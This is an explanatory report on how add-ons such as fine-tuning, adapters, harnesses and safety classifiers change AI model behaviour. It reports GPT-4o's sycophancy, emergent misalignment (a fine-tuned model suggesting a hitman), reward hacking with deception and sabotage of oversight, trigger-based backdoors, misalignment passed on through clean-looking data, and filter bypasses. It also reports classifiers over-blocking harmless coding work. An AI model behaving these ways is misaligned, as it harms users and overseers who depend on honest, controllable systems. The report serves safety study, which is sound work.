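# Unexpected behaviour after an AI model is extended: causes, diagnosis and evidence

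## What add-ons are and what it means that nobody taught a behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict the next word. Few people use one in that raw state. Developers extend it by training it further on chosen examples, attaching small sets of extra weights, putting standing instructions before the user's text, giving it memory and tools, and placing filters around it. Each of these is an add-on, which means anything a developer adds to an existing model to change what it does. The base model is the model before it received the add-on under discussion.

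Sometimes the extended system also does something that nobody asked for or trained. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, which the company had not intended. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). To work out how such behaviour arises and which of many changes caused it, we first need a list of the system's parts.

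### The layers of a deployed system

People use "the model" to mean either an AI model or the whole system built around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, because ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and other software.

Every such system starts with pre-training. The developer feeds a network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between its nodes whenever the network predicts badly. These strengths, called weights, hold whatever the model has learned. The experts' report uses "base model" only for the product of this stage. The wider sense, meaning whatever model a change is applied to, is more useful for diagnosis because developers stack add-ons, and the base model for the fifth change already contains the first four.

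Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a corpus of radiological images. For a language model, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make each word of the wanted answer more probable, given the prompt and the words before it. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. The examples show the model what to do, but they don't specify where the new behaviour should stop. For instance, a set of radiology cases doesn't indicate that the model's cooking advice should stay the same.

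Reinforcement learning dispenses with the answer to copy. In OpenAI's account, the developer gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them, and updates the weights so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less so. The rating comes from several reward signals. Some check whether an answer is correct, others whether it is safe or whether users like it. In the simplest form the total is a weighted sum,

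R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where each r is one signal's score and each w is the weight the developer gives it. A developer who adds a signal to this sum dilutes all the others without touching them.

An adapter is a cheaper way to fine-tune. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the kind that matters most here, low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of matrices, big tables of numbers that each turn one list of numbers into another. LoRA freezes such a matrix W and learns a correction to it:

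W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k. The developer chooses the rank r, which is small, and the constant α scales the correction. A reduces the k input numbers to r, and B maps those r numbers to the d outputs, so everything the adapter learns about this matrix has to pass through r numbers. B starts as all zeros, so at the first step of training the correction is zero and the extended model behaves exactly like its base.

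A 4096 × 4096 matrix W holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A each hold 4096 × 16 = 65,536, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count for a d × k matrix at rank r as r(d + k), compared with dk. The reduction can be far larger over a whole model, since the developer need not adapt every matrix. Hu and colleagues adapted only two of the matrix types in GPT-3, at rank 4, and cut the file that stores each customised version from 350 GB to 35 MB.

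Although LoRA adapters are small, Hu and colleagues found that LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning or better on the four model families they tried. An adapter is convenient for diagnosis because it can be removed. Subtracting the correction from W' restores W, so a developer can put the same questions to the model with and without the adapter. Full fine-tuning leaves no separate part to remove, though a developer who kept the old weights can always return to them.

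The remaining layers act only while the model runs, without changing its weights. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that software adds to the model's intermediate results to push its answer towards or away from some trait. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses steering among the safety uses of research into models' inner workings. A system prompt is text containing standing instructions, which the developer places before the user's text. Memory is also mostly text, made up of facts and lessons from earlier sessions that the software shows the model again when they seem relevant. Tools let the model search the web, run code or move money. The harness is the surrounding software that connects all this and carries out the model's actions.

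Harnesses no longer stay fixed, either. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that rewrite their own memory, prompts and tools based on experience. Such a system can behave differently on Friday than it did on Monday, even though no developer has changed it and its weights are the same.

A layer of this sort can change a model's behaviour a lot or very little. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of plainly harmful requests on its own and 72% inside a harness called DrugAgent. In the same tests, another harness, STELLA, left compliance at or slightly below the model's own level.

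The last type of add-on is the classifier, a filter that detects risky requests. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that on several current Claude models a classifier can decline a request, and the developer can then have another Claude model answer it. A user who notices a sudden drop in quality may therefore be reading answers from a different model. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, records which model produced each answer, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. Safeguards such as these filters can also turn one model into two products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model with different levels of safeguards.

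| Layer | What the developer adds | Does it change the model's weights? | How to take it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training on chosen examples | Yes, possibly all of them | Return to a saved copy |
| Reinforcement learning | Training on scored answers | Yes | Return to a saved copy |
| Adapter | Small extra matrices | It adds to them; the originals stay frozen | Detach or subtract it |
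| Steering vector | Numbers added to intermediate results | No | Stop adding them |
| System prompt | Standing instructions | No | Delete the text |
| Memory | Stored facts and lessons | No | Empty it |
| Tools and harness | Software for acting | No | Call the model directly |
| Classifier with fallback | A filter and a substitute model | No, but another model may answer | Switch off the filter |

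OpenAI changed both kinds of layer when it repaired GPT-4o. Late on the Sunday it changed the system prompt, which quickly softened much of the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours.

### Why "nobody programmed it" explains so little

An engineer who sees odd behaviour in ordinary software looks for the line of code responsible. A trained model has no such line because it learns from data rather than from hand-written instructions. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." No line of code produced GPT-4o's flattery, and none produces its grammar, arithmetic or refusals either. Nearly everything a model does is "unprogrammed", so the word does not distinguish the behaviour that needs explaining from the rest.

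"Untrained" is only a slightly sharper test. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) note that several studies call an ability emergent simply because the model was not explicitly trained for it, with examples ranging from a grasp of numbers to legal reasoning. Most of what a model can do after training on internet-scale text would qualify.

Some layers, above all the system prompt and the harness, do consist of lines that somebody wrote, and engineers are right to check them, because a strange habit may come from one careless sentence in the instructions. Training can also encourage a behaviour that nobody meant to teach. The April 2025 update included a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI observed afterwards that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. If that is right, training did teach flattery,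 in the sense that it rewarded it, although nobody decided that it should. Because intentions are a poor guide to causes, a diagnosis has to find whatever made the behaviour likely, in the data, the scores or the surrounding software.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

Writers often call unexpected behaviour emergent. The word has at least three uses in this field, and each calls for a different comparison.

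The oldest compares small models with large ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper traces the idea to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. The standard example is three-digit addition. In figures repeated by Krakauer and colleagues, a model with 6 billion parameters (roughly, weights) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers dispute whether such jumps come from the models or from the way testers score them; *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) briefly explains the objection.

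An add-on usually doesn't change the model's size, so this meaning seldom fits the cases in this report. But size can still affect what an add-on does. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at their tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. (Other researchers soon got the same benefit from smaller models of a different design.) A developer who tests an add-on with a small, cheap model may therefore learn little about what it will do to the large one.

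The next use of "emergent" compares one model before and after training. It describes a side effect that spread beyond the purpose of the training. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task can lead to broad harmful behaviour. The definition doesn't depend on the model's size, and the side effect need not be unpredictable. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the spread is highly predictable from the base model.

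People also call an effect emergent when it arises only from a combination of parts. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a system whose rules let a certain group of people use the bank accounts on file. An update to the prompt adds Bob to the group, and a separate update to memory adds a bank account. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

To test whether this happens in practice, the researchers kept one model fixed, Qwen3-32B, and used existing methods to generate updates to its memory, prompts, skills and tools, with no attacker involved. They then ran the system with neither update in a pair, each one alone, and both. They counted a pair only if the system stayed safe with neither update and with each alone, and if each update alone left it as useful as before. In the simulated banking environment of AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that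 use tools, 22 of the 157 pairs that met these conditions failed when combined (14%). On a much broader benchmark, 19 of 1,243 failed (about 1.5%). The researchers also found 18 cases in which three updates failed together even though each update and each pair was safe. The experiment is convincing evidence that such failures exist, but it doesn't give a rate for deployed products, because it used only one model and the rate varied about tenfold with the choice of tasks.

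It also shows why parts are normally tested one at a time and why that isn't enough. With n stored updates in each of three components, there are 3n² + n³ ways to combine updates from two or three components. For n = 10 that is 1,300, and each new update adds more.

OpenAI gave a similar explanation for GPT-4o. Its developers had tested several changes separately and each had looked beneficial, but together they may have caused the model's flattery. This is much weaker evidence than the four-way comparison, because OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no results from versions with one of the changes left out.

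Complexity scientists use "emergence" differently, to mean that a system's large-scale behaviour allows a new, shorter description that still predicts it. Fluid dynamics is such a description for a mass of molecules. Krakauer and colleagues think that very few of the findings about language models have much to do with emergence in this sense.

### The questions a diagnosis must answer

Calling a behaviour emergent, in any of these senses, does not identify its cause. Finding the cause means answering five questions in order, because each one assumes an answer to the one before it.

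1. Is the change real? A new scoring rule, a differently worded test or plain chance can make an unchanged model look different. So can a fallback, if the tester has unknowingly graded the substitute model.

2. Is the ability new? The base model may have had it all along, with nobody having asked in the right way. In that case the add-on uncovered the ability, and the search for its origin belongs in the earlier training.

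3. Which component caused the change? The layers that come off easily are the natural place to begin: empty the memory, remove the system prompt, detach the adapter, and run the same test each time. Zhang and colleagues' results are a warning here, since the answer may be two components or three.

4. What in training caused that? The question arises only if the component is one that training produced. If the culprit is a sentence in a prompt or a permission on a tool, the search can stop there. Otherwise it goes on to the examples and the reward signals.

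5. Did the repair work? The behaviour should disappear under the test that first revealed it and under others that the repair did not target, and the rest of what the system does should survive. Restoring an old version, as OpenAI did, can pass this test and still leave the third and fourth questions unanswered.

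## How training an add-on changes behaviour outside its purpose

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task sometimes changes its behaviour much more widely than the developer intended. The best-studied case involved fine-tuning on flawed computer code.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for ordinary help and the assistant replies with code that has a security hole, without warning the user. For example, one user asks for a function that copies a file, and the assistant writes one that copies it but also lets anyone on the computer read, change and run the copy. The requests never mention security. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks, as the researchers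 expected.

Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make a quick buck. In one published answer, the model advised a user who was fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman. The researchers had GPT-4o grade each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values and, separately, for coherence. According to the paper's supplement, they discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and called an answer misaligned if it scored below 30 for values. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. After the same training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini showed almost no effect.

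Any fine-tuning can disturb a model, so the researchers needed to know whether the security holes mattered. They trained one comparison model on secure code in the same format, and another on the same insecure code but with requests that asked for vulnerable code, for instance to teach a class. Neither became broadly misaligned. The second comparison is more informative because that model learned to write exactly the same code as the misaligned one.

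Betley and colleagues suggest that the result depends on the apparent intent behind the answers. Secretly adding security flaws to a stranger's program implies malice, whereas writing the same code to help a teacher does not. An anonymous referee, whose report is in the peer review file that *Nature* published with the paper, objected that this explanation treats the model too much like a person. The teaching request may simply provide a strong, harmless context that stops the effects of training from spreading. Both explanations predict the same result, so the experiment shows that the request matters but not why.

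A third comparison model had learned to comply with harmful requests, but it didn't volunteer harm to people who had asked for none. The insecure-code model could volunteer harm, yet it usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer who checks only refusals after fine-tuning could miss the problem. The researchers also produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a chosen word. A developer who tests such a model with ordinary questions can miss the problem too.

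The form of the question also affects how misaligned the answers are. When the researchers asked for answers in the format of the programming language Python, misalignment rose in every insecure-code model, including some that had seemed aligned before. They saw the same pattern with a dataset of 14,927 number sequences. To make it, they told GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned while it continued lists of numbers, then deleted that instruction. Numbers such as 666 and 911 appeared often in the lists. A model trained on these lists was most misaligned when the test question resembled the training data. Training on lists that GPT-4o wrote without the instruction had almost no effect.

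Stopping the training early doesn't seem to be a good solution. In a version of Alibaba's Qwen model built for coding, the secure-code and insecure-code models' general answers became distinguishable only after about 40 training steps. The model was still improving at its coding task at that point, so a developer who stopped there would lose some of the intended improvement.

One popular theory was that the misalignment came from the safety training that commercial models receive before release. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment on a Qwen model that had only been pre-trained. The model answered every question with code, so they put each question inside a small web application for it to complete. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate, above that of the safety-trained version in the same set-up. The exact rates are uncertain because some outputs, such as a line of code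 that displays an invitation to a cult, are both insecure code and misaligned answers. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the theory.

### Cleaner experiments and the argument over "broad"

The coding version of Qwen was hard to study because few of its answers were misaligned and many were incoherent. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) got a stronger and more coherent effect with new datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports. As before, each innocent question came with a harmful answer, but the answers were written advice instead of code. Misaligned answers rose from 6% to as much as 40%, and coherent ones from 67% to 99%. The misalignment also extended beyond the training topic. After training on extreme sports, 90% of the misaligned answers had nothing to do with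 sport.

The team saw the effect in all nine models it tried, which came from three families and had 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached 9%. Google's Gemma models were harder to misalign. Other researchers found similarly large differences between models and between subjects. The table gives the rates that Chua and colleagues measured after training on subtly harmful advice, as Betley's team reported them to the referees.

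| Subject of the bad advice | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 48% | 18% |
| Law | 40% | 5% |
| Security | 51% | 14% |

Betley and colleagues defend the word "emergent" partly because the effect grows with model size. It often does, but it has also appeared in a model with 1 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so it evidently does not require a large model.

A very small add-on is enough. In the LoRA formula, a rank of 1 reduces B to a single column b and A to a single row a, so that for an input x the correction is

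α(a·x)b.

For every question, such an adapter can push the model's intermediate result only along the direction b, and a·x sets how strongly. One experiment used a single adapter of this kind on one matrix in the 24th of the 48 layers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Misaligned answers reached 9.5% with the sports data, 16% with the medical data and 21.5% with the financial data. Full fine-tuning, which has no such limit, took the same model to 36%, which suggests that the adapter's restriction to one direction is not what causes the general change in behaviour.

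Critics have objected that calling the misalignment "broad" overstates it. The referee pointed out that on 48 further questions, which Betley's team had fixed in advance, the misalignment rate was around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. A commenter on the follow-up work added that GPT-4o's rate on those questions was only 5.7%, compared with 5.2% for the model trained to stop refusing. The commenter also argued that the new datasets produced higher rates by making the test easier to fail, since bad medical advice and bad relationship advice are both plain-English advice given in answer to a question.

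Betley's team told the referee that it wanted to show the effect exists, not to measure its size. It added that GPT-4.1 scored much higher than GPT-4o on the same 48 questions. The insecure-code models, it said, also did worse on two larger public tests, one of truthfulness and one of ethical choices. Soligo told the commenter that the dispute is largely about definitions. Her team defines domains by subject, so going from recommending the wrong vitamin to recommending a pyramid scheme crosses domains, even if both are advice.

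The critics are right that the 20% figure, which comes from eight selected questions, is weak evidence of how often a product would misbehave. But the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions, and after training on sloppy code the model started recommending crimes, which nobody had trained it to do. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) call the result "broad (yet uneven)" in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, which seems about right.

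### Why training finds the general solution

A dataset of bad medical advice is equally consistent with learning to give bad advice about medicine and learning to give bad advice in general. People tend to expect the narrower lesson, and experts surveyed before the original results came out failed to predict the broader one.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues showed that a model can learn the narrow lesson, but it needs help. They added a penalty to the training loss, the number that training tries to make small:

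L = L(medical) + β·D

L(medical) is high when the model finds the bad medical answers improbable. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Here it measures how far the model's answers in other fields have moved from where they were before training, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. An earlier post on the work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, reports that the penalty produced models that gave bad medical advice and normal answers to everything else. Mixing good advice from other fields into the training data had not achieved this, according to a 2025 talk by Soligo. When the team removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted back to the general solution, in which the bad behaviour extends beyond medicine.

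The researchers compared the general and narrow solutions. The general one reached a lower loss with a smaller change to the model, and it was more robust to random changes. Pushing the model towards the general solution also altered its predictions on ordinary pre-training text more than pushing it towards the narrow one. One interpretation is that training picked up something that pre-training had already made important.

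The lower loss is surprising because a narrow solution could in principle fit the medical data just as well. In a discussion of the post, Turner suggested that a narrowly misaligned model does worse because it has to distinguish medical questions from others each time, and it sometimes gets this wrong. The usual loss for one answer is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the answer in the training data, so a confident mistake makes the loss very large.

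Suppose the always-bad model gives every training answer a probability of 0.5, so its average loss is 0.69. Suppose the narrow model gives 98 answers out of 100 a probability of 0.55, but misclassifies the other two questions as non-medical and gives their bad answers a probability of 0.001. Its average loss is 0.72, higher than the always-bad model's even though it does better on 98 questions. The numbers are invented and the explanation is a guess, but the team did find that its general solution gave more bad advice than the narrow one on medical questions held back from training.

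Another account starts from the way networks store concepts. Researchers often picture a concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of a model's intermediate results. A model seems to use more features than this space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and some of them overlap. This is called superposition. If training pushes the model a distance ε along a direction u, a feature stored along v rises as well, by

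ε(u·v),

where u and v both have length 1. With an overlap u·v of 0.3, the neighbouring feature gets 30% of the push without a single training example that mentions it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues list among existing explanations a 2026 paper by Minegishi and colleagues, *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, which applies this idea to the insecure-code result. On such a view, lessons in insecure code would also strengthen whatever harmful features happen to lie nearby.

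Li and colleagues argue that the base model makes the spread predictable, and some evidence agrees with this. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recorded a model's intermediate results for training and test questions, before and after fine-tuning. Where the results for the two kinds of question had overlapped more beforehand, fine-tuning moved them in more similar directions. The model's state before fine-tuning also accounted for between 22% and 52% of the variation in its later alignment scores across test questions. This evidence is correlational, and the team looked at one layer at a time and trained only adapters.

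The two accounts can both be true, since one is about which solutions training tends to reach and the other is about which behaviours change together. They differ on whether the model has a single direction for general harmfulness or many harmful features that partly overlap. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that training on different bad-advice datasets led to the same direction, which supports the single-direction view. Partial overlap more easily explains why the results are uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also varied the learning schedule, hoping that training would reach a better-behaved solution with an equally low loss. They didn't find one, which is what we would expect from the work on the general solution.

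### Cheating, lost refusals and meaningless numbers

Few developers would knowingly fine-tune a product on thousands of insecure programs, and a few stray errors are unlikely to do the same damage. Wang and colleagues, as summarised by Betley's team, mixed good and bad examples and found that broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure or at least 25% of the medical advice examples were bad. But common development practices can also cause side effects.

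Reinforcement learning can cause such changes. A model that learns from scores may find a way to earn a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Taylor and colleagues found that learning to cheat on harmless tasks can lead to emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained models on cheating in real coding tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. In both studies, the researchers supplied the examples of cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic case, in which a model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning itself, and it also developed wider misbehaviour.

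Developers also remove refusals on purpose, for example to make a model useful to security professionals. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) trained two models of about 7 billion parameters to stop refusing in one area, either cybersecurity or safety, and measured refusals in seven areas. Refusals sometimes fell in other areas too. Removing refusals about safety had more effect elsewhere than removing those about cybersecurity, and also lowered refusals about bias. Areas that the model represented similarly in its earlier layers were more likely to be affected together, which again looks like overlap. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, but they measured whether a model complies with bad requests. Betley and colleagues distinguish that from a model that does harm without being asked, so the finding is better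 read as a related side effect than as a replication of their work.

A model can pick up unintended behaviour from training data that contains no bad content. Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a small version of GPT-4.1, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out every reply that contained anything but numbers and punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. This student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Lists from a teacher without the owl instruction produced no such shift.

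The same thing happened with misalignment. Cloud and colleagues used a GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the insecure code as the teacher, and banned 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. They repeated the experiment with the teacher's written reasoning on school mathematics problems, which is much closer to the data developers use. They kept only solutions with the correct answer and no sign of misalignment, discarding 56% of what the teacher wrote. About 8% of that student's answers were misaligned.

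The researchers call this subliminal learning. It requires the teacher and student to share a starting point, or at least to behave very similarly before training. Numbers from one kind of model did not reliably influence another, except between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly were trained from the same initial weights. Putting the lists into the prompt without any training had no effect. Both results are evidence against a hidden code in the numbers, since any competent model should have been able to read one, whether in training or in a prompt.

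Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains the condition. A simple version, with squared error as the measure of imitation, goes like this. Teacher and student start from the same weights. The teacher takes a small training step d that lowers some loss, say a loss for not loving owls. On any set of inputs, its outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student that learns to match those outputs takes a step

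s = εJᵀJd,

where ε is a small positive number. The overlap between the two steps is

s·d = ε‖Jd‖²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, and its owl loss falls too, unless the teacher's step happens to leave these particular outputs unchanged. The inputs can be about anything. But the argument needs the same J for both models, and they have the same J only because they start from the same weights. The theorem covers one small step, so it explains the direction of the effect and not why the owl figure rose as far as 60%.

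Subliminal learning, rather than the meaning of 666, may have caused the misalignment in the experiment with evil numbers, because GPT-4o both wrote the lists and learned from them. Cloud and colleagues raise this possibility. Subliminal learning can hardly explain the bad-advice results, because GPT-4o wrote that data and models from other families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) learned from it.

Developers can't tell whether training data is safe just by reading it. If an early version of a model has learned an unwanted behaviour, training the next version on its output could pass that behaviour on even when the output looks clean, since the two versions usually share a starting point.

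### Why two harmless adapters can do harm together

All these experiments changed a model once. Developers also combine add-ons, and adapters make this tempting because one can simply add their corrections to the same weights:

W' = W + D₁ + D₂,

where D₁ and D₂ are the finished corrections from two adapters. If a network consisted of this one matrix, testing each adapter alone would be enough. The output would be Wx + D₁x + D₂x, the original answer plus the two separate effects.

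A real network passes its results through many matrices in turn. Take just two, W and then V, and let the first adapter add D to W while the second adds E to V. Together they compute

(V + E)(W + D) = VW + VD + EW + ED.

A developer can detect the term VD by testing the first adapter alone, and EW by testing the second alone. The term ED exists only when both adapters are attached, so neither test can reveal it. When both corrections are small, the product ED is usually even smaller, which is one reason merging often works.

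Between the matrices, however, networks apply nonlinear functions, so the combined effect of two adapters can differ from the sum of their separate effects. For example, a unit might output zero until its input passes 1, and then output the excess. If two adapters each add 0.6 to an input of zero, neither activates the unit alone, but together they raise its input to 1.2 and it outputs 0.2. If that unit helps to turn on a harmful behaviour, each adapter passes its safety test when tested separately, but the merged model fails.

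In the work on emergent misalignment, bad-advice datasets on different subjects pushed models in the same direction. Two adapters with mildly flawed training data could each push a model slightly in that direction, with effects too small to show up in testing individually but large enough to show up when combined. This is an inference from separate findings, and the algebra shows only that such failures are possible, not how common they are. The four-way comparison that Zhang, Liu and colleagues used for prompts and memory can test whether a given pair of adapters fails this way.

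## How safety add-ons change more than they target

Developers add some layers specifically to make a model safer, and these can have side effects too. Filters and standing instructions act while the model runs, whereas safety training changes its weights.

### How a classifier with fallback works

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra filters, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted partners. The company did the same in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The September system card describes how the cybersecurity filter works, and the June system card (Anthropic, 2026) explains what the user then sees.

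1. A probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's intermediate results, screens all traffic. It escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity.
2. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, examines the escalated exchange. Its verdict and the probe's together decide whether to block.
3. If they block, the strong model doesn't answer. In Anthropic's apps, the request goes automatically to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.
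4. The app tells the user which model replied. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal with a stated reason unless they have turned the fallback on.

Anthropic defends this design in its launch announcement by arguing that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better for the user than a refusal, and that the filters made it possible to release Fable 5 at all. The filters also seem to work. In tests where no one tried to evade them, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on cyber-attack tasks. An external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak (a trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour), although UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short test.

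The cost depends on how often the filter intervenes. If q is the share of tasks that go to the weaker model, then

score of the system = (1 − q) × strong + q × weak.

Suppose the filter diverts 10% of tasks from the strong model, which scores 80, to the weak one, which scores 60. The system scores 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78, two points less than the strong model alone.

This simple version assumes that the diverted tasks are as hard as the others. It also uses a single value of q, though q can vary widely between users. The same system would score 62 for a security team with 90% of its tasks diverted.

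Published figures for how often Fable 5's filters trigger vary widely. Anthropic said at launch that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Digital Applied (2026), drawing on the system card, reports a rate of 20.9% for trials on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports a rate of 100% on ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled version. A filter could easily misclassify that task as an attempt to reverse-engineer the program.

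Longer tasks are probably interrupted more often as well, because the filter can intervene at each step. If it had a 1% chance of flagging each step, independently of the others, it would interrupt about 40% of 50-step tasks (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

Any filter for a rare danger will mostly affect innocent people. In an invented example, 100 out of a million requests are harmful. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 3% of the rest will stop 99 harmful requests and about 30,000 harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin.

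### Why Fable 5 seemed weaker in July

On June 12 the US government put export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's filters and have it identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1. It admitted that the new classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

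The benefit of this addition is questionable. Anthropic said that the technique had produced only routine defensive work and that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. But an outside party had shown a way past the filters, and the company wanted to block it.

In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) writes that users concluded the model had become less intelligent, but a rerun by the testing group BridgeBench suggested that the filter was the cause. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports another rerun, on Mercor's own benchmarks. The overall score on APEX-SWE, its software engineering test, fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%, but the loss was very uneven.

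| Mercor's test | June release | July release |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, integration tasks | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| APEX-SWE, observability tasks | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| APEX-Agents, professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

In observability tasks, the model debugs software using the kind of data that a running product generates. Anthropic had warned about debugging, and the score on these tasks fell by 19 points. A general loss of ability should also have affected the professional work, which barely changed. Mercor blames the classifier, and the pattern supports this, though Mercor didn't publish a run with the classifier switched off.

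It also published no fallback rate, and the rate can't be worked out from the scores alone. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE as a whole. If it does about as well on the observability tasks, around 79% of them would have had to move to it to explain the fall. If all the diverted tasks failed, 28% would be enough. The true share could be anywhere between these figures, because a model that takes over partway through another model's work may do worse than usual.

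### One set of weights, two scores

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 offer a cleaner comparison because, according to the system card, their weights are identical. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, a difference of 5.1 points. The standard error, a measure of how much a score varies by chance, is between 1.6 and 2 points for each model. The difference is about two standard errors when both models' errors are combined, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

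The system card gives the two scores without explaining the difference. A footnote on the launch page, which paddo quotes, attributes the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The tasks cover subjects such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs. As paddo points out, none of these is cybersecurity, so the safeguards apparently intervened by mistake.

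How many mistakes depends on what happened to the diverted tasks. Rearranging the formula gives

q = (strong − system) / (strong − weak).

If every diverted task scored zero, the filter diverted 8.4% of tasks (5.1/60.9). If a substitute model took over and scored, say, 40%, the filter diverted 24% (5.1/20.9). paddo assumes that Opus 4.8 took over, but also quotes Anthropic as saying that on two other benchmarks, OSWorld and AutomationBench, Fable 5.1 received a zero whenever the safeguards intervened. Two testers can therefore get different scores from the same model and filter if they count interventions differently.

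On actual cybersecurity tasks, the classifier intervenes so consistently that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8. That is the intended effect.

The filter can also make the system slightly less safe by some measures. When Anthropic ran its automated behaviour audit with the filters and fallbacks switched on, several scores got a little worse. The fallback models answer some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. According to paddo, 64% of requests in one of Anthropic's tests of resistance to attack went to a fallback model, and every successful attack came from a fallback response, with none from the 2,826 responses from Fable 5.1 itself.

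The filter sends the most suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, so these figures don't prove that Opus is so much easier to attack. The audit is better evidence because it compared whole systems, and the effect there was small. Anthropic adds that a weaker model can do less damage when it does comply.

A better classifier can reduce all these side effects. According to paddo, Anthropic claims that the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5.1 block 60% fewer harmless requests than before.

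### Fable 5's hidden limits

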